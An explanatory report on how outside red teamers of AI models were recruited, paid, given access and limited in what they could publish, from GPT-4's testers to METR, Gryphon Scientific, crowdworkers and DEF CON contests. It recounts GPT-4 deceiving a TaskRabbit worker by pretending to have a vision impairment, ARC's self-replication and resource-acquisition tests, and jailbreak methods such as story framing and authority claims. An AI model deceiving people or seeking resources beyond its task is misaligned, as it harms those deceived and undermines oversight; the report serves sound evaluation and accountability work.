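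OpenAI could have chosen which of the testers' recommendations to follow without being the only one able to see all the findings. Someone had to choose, because experts can be wrong or contradict each other, and acting on every complaint would produce a model that refused far too much. OpenAI also knew better than any single tester how a change would affect the rest of the product.

The cards do not contain enough information to check how OpenAI used its discretion. OpenAI did not publish how many problems the GPT-4 testers reported, how many it fixed, or which ones it decided to accept. Its main figures on the effect of its safety work also help little. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. This compares the finished product with an older model, so it does not show how much GPT-4 improved after the experts reported their findings.

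How testers' findings are reported matters more if governments treat red teaming as evidence that a model is safe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found that significant questions remain about what the term means and what role the practice can play in regulation. Data & Society warned against using red teaming as a seal of approval, because testers can assess only the interactions they try. It also argued that a closed process, such as one run only by a company's own engineers, misses a chance to build public trust. OpenAI's process was more open, since the company brought in outsiders and named most of them. A regulator would still need the testers' original reports, or a summary the testers had approved, to judge whether OpenAI had dealt with what they found.

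## Testing organisations: ARC Evals, Gryphon Scientific and others

Testing organisations could put several people on one question for months and write software that repeated an experiment thousands of times, which individual experts seldom had the time or tools to do. The organisations used these advantages well in 2023, but had little more control than individuals over what became public.

### ARC Evals and GPT-4

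OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 to look for power-seeking, a tendency to gain power and resources. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to seek money, computing power and protection from shutdown, whatever their developers intended, because these are useful for almost any goal. ARC tested for one form of power-seeking by checking whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources.

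ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the code the model wrote. The set-up also let the model reason in writing before it acted and pass jobs to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a system, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could keep going by earning more money, setting up further copies and making itself harder to disrupt.

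ARC tested parts of this problem as separate tasks. These included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding traces on the current server, making sensible high-level plans, and hiring people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

In the best-known example from the GPT-4 system card, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a stranger to finish a task, but little evidence of how well it could act alone, because OpenAI did not report how many attempts ARC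 had made or how much its staff had helped.

ARC tested several early versions of the model and found them ineffective at replicating autonomously. It did not test the version that OpenAI released, which had a longer context window and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI acknowledged that these improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions.

ARC also could not fine-tune the model. A model that fails at a long task may do much better after further training on examples of that task, and someone who stole the model could do that training. ARC's tests therefore could not establish the upper limit of GPT-4's abilities.

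OpenAI disclosed these limits but drew inconsistent conclusions from them. In the card's introduction, it wrote that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating autonomously. Later in the card, it wrote that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge GPT-4-launch. The second statement describes the evidence better. OpenAI released the model before ARC had done either experiment.

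### What ARC Evals had agreed to

ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would separate from ARC, and in December it became METR, an independent non-profit, according to METR's *Updates*. METR later wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It called both projects informal pilots or research collaborations, which did not provide meaningful oversight.

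METR, then called ARC Evals, worked under NDA with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic shared Claude 2 with the team in the first half of 2023. METR had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would influence a decision to release a model. It also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, though it gave details only for GPT-4.

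If ARC had found that GPT-4 could copy itself, its agreement would have given it no right to warn the public or a government. OpenAI might well have delayed the release and published the result, but the terms METR described did not require it to do either. In this respect, an organisation with a specialised team was in much the same position as a single expert.

METR wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and compute credits, which pay for the use of computing power or models. It did not mention a fee. Credits are valuable to a group that runs many experiments, and a company could have influence over the group because it can stop providing them. That influence is probably weaker than it would be with fees, because an organisation can't pay salaries with credits.

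### Gryphon Scientific and Anthropic

Anthropic's first large test by outside biosecurity experts took place at about the same time. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) reports that the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with the experts, who tried to get harmful biological information from its model. The company did not name their employer.

Gryphon Scientific almost certainly did at least some of the outside testing of Anthropic's models. Rocco Casagrande (2023), the consultancy's executive chair, wrote in a *Written Statement* for a US Senate forum in December 2023 that Anthropic had originally approached Gryphon to red-team its models. Gryphon had been doing such work since February.

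The experts and Anthropic first defined which information was dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to pose a threat. A person planning an attack needs many correct pieces of information in sequence, so one alarming answer is not enough. Gryphon wrote several dozen questions covering the whole process of making and using a biological weapon.

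Gryphon's staff asked each question at least ten times to allow for chance variation in the answers. According to Casagrande, the models often made mistakes or invented answers. But they answered almost every question accurately at least once, and some critical questions nearly every time. A staff member who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory studying a pandemic-capable virus found that the models could solve common problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level.

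Repeating the questions made Gryphon's results more informative than a collection of screenshots. A user who can try again needs only one good answer, but someone without training may not recognise it. A question that the model gets right nearly every time is more worrying, because the user doesn't have to choose between answers.

Gryphon also tested versions of the models that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the simulated earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study one year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models able to give real help with misuse might exist a year later. His forecast assumed that progress would continue at a similar rate, which even a large experiment comparing past and current performance could not establish.

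An outsider could not have run that comparison without the developers' cooperation, and few of the individual experts who tested GPT-4 probably had the time for it. Anthropic's project took 150 hours, all on one subject, which was nearly four times the longest stint Murgia reported for a GPT-4 expert. Anthropic thought any project of this kind would need more than 100 hours, partly because experts in biology first have to learn how to get good answers from a model.

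Anthropic built the experts a secure interface that lacked the safety monitoring and enforcement used on its public product, so they could ask about weapons without setting off safeguards intended for ordinary users. The model itself may still have refused some requests, since Anthropic wrote that the experts had learned to jailbreak it.

### What Gryphon's work did and did not establish

Anthropic reported that its model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge, and that larger models were more capable. It thought the risk was small at the time but could become serious within two to three years. Changes to training made harmful answers less common, and filters that Anthropic added to its public model made a series of dangerous answers harder to obtain.

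Anthropic withheld the detailed findings because it considered them highly sensitive, but it briefed governments and other AI developers. Casagrande could give only a summary of what was safe to make public, though he described the methods more specifically than Anthropic did. Neither published the questions, the answers or a table of scores.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most red teaming, because a full set of questions with correct answers would directly help an attacker. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how Gryphon decided that an answer was accurate, so they have to trust two organisations with an interest in the result. Anthropic wanted to show that it took the risk seriously, and Gryphon sold expertise in reducing it.

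Casagrande also acknowledged that asking a model questions can show that it provides dangerous knowledge, but not that it helps more than a search engine or a library. He described an experiment that the research organisation RAND ran with Gryphon, in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and others with only the internet. The teams with a model planned the operational side significantly better, but there was no significant difference in the science. He called the result preliminary because there were few teams, and some participants may have used the models badly.

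Anthropic later hired Gryphon again to identify other kinds of biological misuse that its models should refuse to help with. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts and came up with scenarios such as collapsing an ecosystem or reconstructing text removed from sensitive scientific papers. This went further than asking an outside organisation to attack a model, because it gave Gryphon some influence over what Anthropic should look for next.

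Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande said what Gryphon charged. The firm was working with several developers by the end of 2023, so it had a reason to keep its clients happy, yet its findings were alarming. Alarming findings could also bring a biosecurity consultancy more work, which is one reason the missing scores matter.

### Google's outside groups

Google gave outside groups narrower access to its Gemini model. They tested a system with safety training and filters already in place and could not fine-tune it. Google did not share the results at the time.

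Because such a test uses a late version of the model, refusals can hide what the model knows. ARC had the opposite problem with GPT-4, because it had access to early versions but not the finished model. Gryphon had the best access of the three for its purpose, because safety monitoring was off and it could use versions that simulated earlier models.

### Payment since 2023

Payment has become more routine. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to every outside organisation that assesses its models. Some decline, and others receive money, credits for using the models, or both. OpenAI said that payment never depends on the result.

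That rule removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a tester may still hope for another contract. Leonard Tang told Sherwood News that he had helped to start Haize Labs because nobody could take AI companies' claims about safety at face value. He wanted a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". OpenAI paid Haize Labs to test GPT-4o, and Anthropic was also a customer. Having two competing clients partly protects a firm if it loses one, but it still depends on the industry it tests.

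Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Financial independence is easier to achieve than operational independence. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but no amount of money lets an organisation study unreleased models without the cooperation of the companies that own them.

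METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR admitted in the report that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the project's design and some of its judgements. It did not challenge many redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions. The admission makes the report more credible, but it also means that the absence of a criticism can't be read as approval.

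### Access since 2023

Organisations now often get the kinds of access that ARC lacked. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final candidates for release. Organisations that tested GPT-5 for biological and cybersecurity risks had versions with and without safety mitigations. Several others could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI said this could help them notice when a model was deliberately performing badly on a test.

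Fine-tuning remains harder to delegate to outside testers. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, which anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model itself to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside organisations reviewed the methods and results over several weeks, but few of them had the equipment to repeat such large experiments. This arrangement made them more dependent on OpenAI's own work, though OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. It published no such list for the GPT-4 testers.

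In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's, including company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team, according to an article on a Japanese news site (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic said it wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

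Deeper access creates security risks on the testers' side. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a configuration error had let models reach the internet during exercises that were supposed to be isolated from it. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models for cybersecurity risks, was running the exercises. Attackers also stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Such incidents give AI companies a legitimate reason to make access depend on good security, which favours organisations large enough to afford it.

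*How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's own precautions, which include six levels of secrecy and an animal code name for each unreleased model. Only the researchers evaluating a model may see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them that even denying that they have access to a model can reveal something. Staff may comment on a developer only if public information supports what they say.

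These rules make it easier for a company to trust METR with a secret. They also give a worried researcher a few colleagues who know about the same model and may discuss it, which Labenz lacked in 2022. But because of a rule against comments based on private information, METR can warn people outside the company almost only through official publications.

### Who decides what becomes public

In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testing organisations. One excerpt allows testers to use their work for non-commercial research and publication if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. It treats the output of unreleased models, and anything a tester creates with them, as confidential. Another excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, with an exception for trade secrets. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial results from a publicly released version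 of a model without approval.

Both excerpts require an organisation to get OpenAI's permission before publishing its tests of a version that has not yet launched. Apart from disclosures that a law or court requires, neither makes an exception for a tester who believes the model is unsafe. One also makes the agreement's terms confidential. If the 2022 and 2023 contracts had a similar clause, that would help explain why testers have said so little about those contracts.

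OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and pointed to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it had approved. Fact-checking is useful because outsiders can misunderstand an unfamiliar system, but a company could correct errors without a right of approval, for instance by publishing a reply.

METR has worked under several arrangements. Lucas Sato, a member of its staff, described the redactions in a report for OpenAI, apparently the one on GPT-5. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the terms of a lighter review for Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the terms of its first study with the deeper access.

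| METR's work | Company's control over publication | What METR disclosed about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, by 2023 | NDA, with no right for METR to disclose findings | Nothing specific |
| Report on an OpenAI model, 2025 | Review before publication | The kinds of material removed |
| Study of four companies, early 2026 | No approval of the report, but a right to redact and to withdraw silently | Only redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
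| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Right to veto or redact | That there were none |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Right to redact non-public information | That Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence |

Sato thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. The redactions included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said that none of the redactions had changed METR's conclusions or tone.

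METR made a larger concession in its study of four companies. Any participant could leave before approving the use of its information, and readers would not know. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell from the report whether another company joined and then withdrew. METR still considered these terms better than earlier agreements that required it to submit certain reports for approval. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor changes.

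Anthropic did not use its veto over the misalignment review. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that they had changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed the text. They based their work only on Anthropic's internal risk report and expected later projects to have different terms. An unused veto can still affect what authors write, but METR had shown in May that it would publish criticism. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) wrote that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

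Under the newer terms, METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on material that Anthropic had removed. The disclosure rule is METR's own transparency standard, and it proved necessary in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

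Readers therefore had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, although METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. It disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models had plausibly already crossed.

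## Crowdworkers and contest entrants

Unlike an organisation such as METR, which can negotiate with a developer, crowdworkers and contest entrants have to accept the terms on offer or not take part. Companies used both groups to get many attempts at breaking a model, and did not select them for expertise.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on its language models from 324 people in the United States. It recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each attack was a conversation in which the worker tried to make one of the models behave badly.

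In the task described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, workers first read the instructions and warnings and agreed to the terms. Before each conversation, they briefly described in writing the attack they planned. They then chatted with the model, usually for one to four turns. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could then choose to do more.

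Anthropic gave workers a few example topics and asked them to be creative, keep to one topic per attack and avoid obvious profanity. It let them decide what counted as "harmful". It tested models of three sizes, each with four levels of safety measures, and assigned the models at random without telling workers which one they had.

Showing two replies gave workers twice as many chances to catch a bad answer. Anthropic also used the workers' choices between replies to train a reward model that scored harmfulness, and used the scores to make its chatbots safer. The crowdworkers' judgements therefore went almost directly into training, whereas OpenAI's staff had to interpret an expert's report before they could act on it.

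Mechanical Turk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Anthropic found that they could finish at least two sets an hour, or $15 to $19 of work. The lower figure equaled California's minimum wage in 2022. Upwork freelancers received $20 an hour. Most of the GPT-4 experts interviewed by the Financial Times earned five times as much.

Anthropic estimated that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, about the same as the low estimate for all the GPT-4 experts' fees. Engineering and computing raised Anthropic's total cost at least tenfold.

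The safety professionals Anthropic consulted had advised it to pay workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of reading harmful text. Anthropic did so on Upwork but paid by the set on Mechanical Turk. Some workers responded by reusing a template that asked for an insulting word, starting with a given letter, for some group. They changed the group and the letter each time, which earned them money quickly but taught Anthropic very little.

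About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and so most of the ideas in the dataset. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, or about 125 sets. At two sets an hour, that would have taken each worker about 60 hours and earned them $900 to $1,200. The busiest crowdworkers may therefore have attacked models for longer than most of the GPT-4 experts did, for much less money. The other 270 or so crowdworkers averaged fewer than 30 attacks each. Anthropic checked whether differences between workers had distorted its comparison of models and found no significant effect.

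Anthropic also couldn't tell whether workers knew enough to judge some of the answers, such as instructions for building a bomb. None of the attacks asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's own staff found a type of attack missing from the published data, in which a user asks the model to play a malevolent character. The company suggested bringing in specialist organisations for technical subjects, and did much the same for biology the following year.

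### Warnings and the well-being survey

In its instructions, Anthropic told workers what kinds of content they might see. It made no topic compulsory and encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for risk, take breaks and alternate with less unpleasant tasks. It also warned them that it might publish their conversations without names, and told them to leave out personal details.

A second group, all from Upwork, read and rated a sample of 1,000 conversations that other people had written. Anthropic considered this task potentially riskier. The reviewers could preview each conversation and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with the researchers, who were in touch daily.

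The well-being survey went to the reviewers. Fifteen people submitted 49 responses, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average rating was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive". Some added that the work was fun.

These results are reassuring for a small group with good support, but they are weak evidence about the 307 people on Mechanical Turk, who did not have the shared channel. The survey was voluntary and Anthropic sent it out irregularly, so it could easily have missed anyone who stopped because the material upset them. Anthropic wrote that the people who carried out the attacks also enjoyed the task, but it published scores only for the reviewing.

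The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their ratings scored only 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when reduced to success or failure. People could reasonably disagree about how bad an offensive reply was, so any count of successful attacks is less certain than it looks.

### Meta's testers

Meta had more than 350 people test Llama 2, a language model it released for download in July 2023, according to its paper *Llama 2* (2023). They were employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors, and included specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights and creative writing. Meta gave only a combined total, so it is unclear how many were outsiders. It is also unclear what the contractors and vendors' staff earned.

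Meta revealed more about what its testing achieved than OpenAI, which published no comparable figures for GPT-4. Meta ran several rounds over a period of months and counted how many prompts each person found per hour that made the model break its rules. For the smallest version of Llama 2, that rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Each new candidate model also withstood, on average, 90% of the prompts that had succeeded in the previous round, though this figure covers only known attacks.

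### The contest at DEF CON

Anthropic's study helped bring about the largest public contest of the period. AI Village, which runs AI events at DEF CON, wanted visitors to attack generative models. Deliberately producing hate speech would break the convention's code of conduct, so the group sent DEF CON the study and testimony from AI red-teamers. DEF CON told the group to find willing companies first.

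According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, companies lost interest in its planned red-teaming event after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the public began posting embarrassing outputs online. By the end of January, AI Village had decided to cancel. The non-profit SeedAI revived the plan with a trial for students in March, and the White House's science office then gave its support. The companies signed up on condition that the models would be anonymous and that disclosure would wait until six months after the event.

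*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides on the initial data, reports 2,244 participants over two and a half days in August 2023. Each session lasted 50 minutes. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, and entrants could not see which company's model they were attacking. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reported that at least one model had few or no safeguards, while NVIDIA's had more protection than others.

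Entrants chose from 21 challenges. They might try to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a law, or give a harmful answer in another language that it refused to give in English. Harder challenges earned more points. Entrants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and human graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions.

Like Anthropic's reviewers, the graders had trouble with definitions. In one challenge, entrants had to make a model describe some group of people as less valuable than others. When a model called doctors more valuable than people in other professions, the graders could not agree whether it had failed. At a trial event in July, one organiser had been unable to grade several entries because he lacked the cultural background.

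Only the three winners received prizes, each an NVIDIA graphics card worth $4,500. Their total value was equivalent to about $6 per participant.

AI Village took precautions against distress, partly because DEF CON attracts teenagers. CyberScoop also interviewed an 11-year-old entrant, who was delighted to have got directions to a volcano that didn't exist. AI Village dropped image generators because it thought images had more psychological impact than text. It also avoided common triggers and had a therapist on call, though nobody asked for one.

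### What entrants could publish

The disclosure rule was modelled on how software security flaws are handled: people who find a flaw usually give the maker time to fix it before they publish. The organisers had entrants work on secured laptops, partly to reduce the temptation to break the rule.

Some entrants described their successes to reporters during the convention or soon after. CyberScoop reported that entrants had got models to write a love song to the Holocaust, give out apparent credit card numbers and accept a false constitutional right to violence. The companies evidently could not keep such stories out of the press, but readers could not tell which model was responsible, so anonymity protected the companies' reputations better than the six-month delay did.

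The organisers released initial statistics later in August. Fortune (2023) had reported that the findings would be public by about February, but they came out on 3 April 2024, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). According to the summary of the organisers' report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful methods, such as asking for a story or claiming to be an authority on a subject, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. An innocent user could therefore mislead a model by accident.

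The organisers also made the conversations available to researchers, but didn't say which company's model had produced them. Outsiders therefore couldn't use the published data to compare the companies, which is what a customer or regulator would most want to do. "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like," Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop. Employees of Cohere and Google, two of the companies under test, helped write the report, and all the partners could review the text before publication. The authors said they had done the analysis independently.

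### How the terms compared with the experts'

| | GPT-4 experts | Anthropic's crowdworkers | DEF CON entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | About $100 an hour for most of those interviewed | About $15 to $19 an hour on Mechanical Turk, or more for fast workers; $20 on Upwork | None, apart from three prizes |
| Time | Mostly 10 to 40 hours over several months | Sets of five conversations, repeated at will | 50 minutes a session |
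| Secrecy | An NDA covering the programme's existence, by one tester's account | No NDA mentioned; Anthropic could publish the conversations | Disclosure six months after the event |
| Credit | 41 people named | An anonymous number in the dataset | Winners listed by username |

Crowdworkers received the least credit of any group but left the fullest public record. Anyone can download what Mechanical Turk workers typed in 2022 and how the model replied, while most of what the GPT-4 experts reported is known only through OpenAI's summaries. A crowdworker who found something important has no easy way to prove it to an employer, whereas a GPT-4 expert can at least point to the acknowledgements.

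### The labour objection

Mass testing can look like a way for rich companies to get unpleasant work done cheaply. CyberScoop described hackers as the labour the AI industry hoped to use to find flaws in its models, at a time when billions of dollars flowed into the leading firms. The crowdworkers earned little for producing and reading abuse, and almost all the contest entrants earned nothing.

Companies can reply that the participants knew what the testing involved. This is convincing for the contest, because about 2,500 people queued before the doors opened on the first day, nobody's income depended on entering, and entrants could attack a commercial model without breaking its terms of service. It is less convincing for Mechanical Turk, where someone who needs the money may accept a task they would rather avoid. Anthropic's decision to let workers choose their own topics helped more than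 the warnings did, because workers could avoid the worst subjects and still be paid.

Companies were probably attracted to DEF CON by the number and variety of testers rather than the saving on wages. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company couldn't do red teaming on that scale itself and needed people with different backgrounds to try different angles. If every entrant had one session, the contest produced about 1,870 hours of testing, close to the high estimate for the GPT-4 experts. Paying everyone $20 an hour would have cost about $37,000, which eight AI companies could easily have afforded between them.

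The organisers also wanted wide participation for its own sake. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, said in NVIDIA's *Strength in Numbers* that without a large and diverse group of testers, "AI will just mirror its creators". SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, about a tenth of all entrants. Anthropic's crowd was less varied than its size suggests. Among the 115 workers who answered a demographic survey, about two thirds had a degree, more than 80% were white and none were under 25.

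Recruiting a wider range of people did not necessarily make the tests more varied. The credit card challenge attracted 2,350 conversations and the one on inconsistencies between languages only 414, even though a doctoral student from MIT found that models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English. Entrants had 50 minutes and were ranked on a leaderboard, so most had good reason to look for quick points.

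Participants also had no say in what counted as a failure or what the companies did afterwards. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) want the public to have a larger role. Their recommendations, according to TLDR Responsible AI's *Executive Summary* of the report, include meaningful participation "beyond data annotation exercises". The crowdworker study fell short of that standard because its participants supplied and labelled data for a purpose Anthropic had already set. The contest came somewhat closer because non-profits designed it with the companies and published the results.

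Publishing the results is the best answer to the charge of exploitation. Anthropic released its dataset for free in August 2022, although it expected that people might pick out the worst examples to embarrass it. Other developers could use the data to build their own safeguards, so the workers' effort did not benefit only the company that had paid for it.

### Later contests and hired testers

Carson told CyberScoop that paid AI red teaming was "an industry waiting to be built". Contests have since moved in that direction, offering more money and demanding more of entrants.

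The next DEF CON contest, in 2024, focused on one model and asked for reports of systematic flaws instead of single bad answers, according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *To Err is AI* (2024), a case study of the event, presents it as a trial of a coordinated disclosure process designed for AI, which independent testers had lacked. The organisers rewarded individual reports and also gave prizes.

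Farley's *GRT2 Review* shows how much more work a report took. He had to dispute a specific figure in the model's documentation, so he resubmitted one report with nine more examples and the percentage of wrong answers. By closing time he had submitted six reports, four of which had already earned rewards. Such evidence gives some idea of how often the model fails, but a competitor whose report is rejected earns nothing for the hours spent on it.

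In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long contest to break AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 of them successful, against 22 models. The models were again anonymous during the contest. Prizes totaled $171,800.

That is more than 12 times the value of the prizes at DEF CON in 2023, but only about ten cents per attempt, or $2.77 per successful attempt. Anthropic had paid its Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation, whether or not the attack worked. An attempt may be much shorter than a conversation, but a prize contest can still collect far more attacks for the money because it doesn't pay for those that fail.

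OpenAI took a different approach to publication that year with its downloadable model gpt-oss-20b. It invited people to find new vulnerabilities through Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. According to TheJoAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, teams could submit up to five issues, each with a report that others could reproduce, and were expected to upload their findings as datasets. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an entrant called ndurner wrote publicly about receiving an honourable mention and planned a longer technical report. The GPT-4 experts could not write publicly about their testing before GPT-4 was released. OpenAI had much less to protect with gpt-oss-20b, because users could already examine and modify it.

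Companies that supply workers to AI developers now offer experts as well as general labour. One of them, micro1, had specialists in fields including chemistry, neuroscience and linguistics write prompts to test five models, among them Claude, GPT and Gemini. The specialists recorded the results in a standard template and labelled each prompt for intent, type of risk and cultural context. There is no sign that the models' developers commissioned the study. If developers hire testers this way, the vendor recruits them and probably handles their contracts, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn what the testers earn or what they have agreed to keep secret.

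## The OpenAI Red Teaming Network and other standing arrangements

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised that outsiders would test its most powerful future models. Two months later, it began to build its own list of approved experts so that it wouldn't have to search for testers before every release. Developers can also avoid that search by hiring testers through a vendor.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

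In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Most of the companies already ran internal red teaming. According to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, this was the first time all of them had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red teaming, drawing on "independent domain experts", for all major public releases of new models within scope. They would pay particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised to publish the results of adversarial testing, but could withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible.

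The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL·E 2, so a company could release a new model at GPT-4's level without any outside test. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for companies that signed in September, set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model, which brought in developers who were behind the leaders.

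The July text doesn't specify how many experts a company must invite, how long they should have, what the company should pay them or what it may ask them to keep secret. It also doesn't define "independent".

OpenAI's first major new model after signing was the image generator DALL·E 3. In an October statement for the UK's AI safety summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote that testers had checked whether the model could produce diagrams or visual instructions useful for making or obtaining weapons. They found minimal risk, partly because the pictures were inaccurate and the system refused some requests. In the same statement, OpenAI listed its open call for the Red Teaming Network as part of its progress on the commitments.

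### Why OpenAI wanted a standing pool

When OpenAI announced the Network on 19 September 2023, it said it wanted something more continuous than "one-off engagements and selection processes prior to major model deployments". It did not mention the White House, but both reasons are probably genuine. A company that has promised outside testing for every major release has to find testers repeatedly, and vetting them in advance saves time.

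A standing pool also helps when a company can't predict which expertise it will need. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that outside testing had been most valuable when a model gained new abilities or forms of interaction that had no reliable benchmarks. For instance, a model that speaks raises questions about accents, impersonation and privacy that chemists and security researchers would be poorly placed to answer. A company with a broad pool can also call on a linguist.

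Companies can instead rely on their own staff, whom Ahmad and colleagues thought useful as testers in the early stages and when intellectual property or legal concerns made outside testing impractical. Contracts signed in advance could reduce those concerns, but OpenAI did not say whether network members would sign an NDA when they joined or for each project.

### The terms

OpenAI accepted applications until 1 December 2023, chose members on a rolling basis and aimed to notify applicants by the end of the year. It listed 26 fields, twice the 13 from which it had mainly recruited for GPT-4. They included physics, anthropology, finance, child safety, biometrics and steganography. Steganography is the hiding of messages inside other material, and is related to the GPT-4 testers' finding that the model could encode text. Nuclear risk, which the GPT-4 exercise had covered, was not on the list,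 but OpenAI said it was open to other fields.

OpenAI looked for applicants with demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for AI safety, no conflicts of interest, and fluency in more than one language. It also wanted geographic variety and people from underrepresented groups. Applicants did not need experience with AI.

| | GPT-4 exercise | Red Teaming Network |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | OpenAI approached most testers; at least one customer asked to join | Public application |
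| Selection | Mainly research or experience in the risk areas | Expertise, no conflicts of interest, variety of background, location and language |
| Time | Mostly 10 to 40 hours over several months | Agreed with each member; as little as 5 hours a year |
| Pay | About $100 an hour for most of those interviewed; at least one person unpaid | Pay for time on projects, at an unpublished rate; none for membership alone |
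| Secrecy | An NDA covering the programme's existence, by one tester's account | An NDA, with some work possibly confidential indefinitely |
| Own research | Terms unknown | Members may publish it |
| Stage of testing | Before release | Various stages, including after release |
| Contact with other testers | A shared Slack channel | Discussion of general practices and findings between projects |
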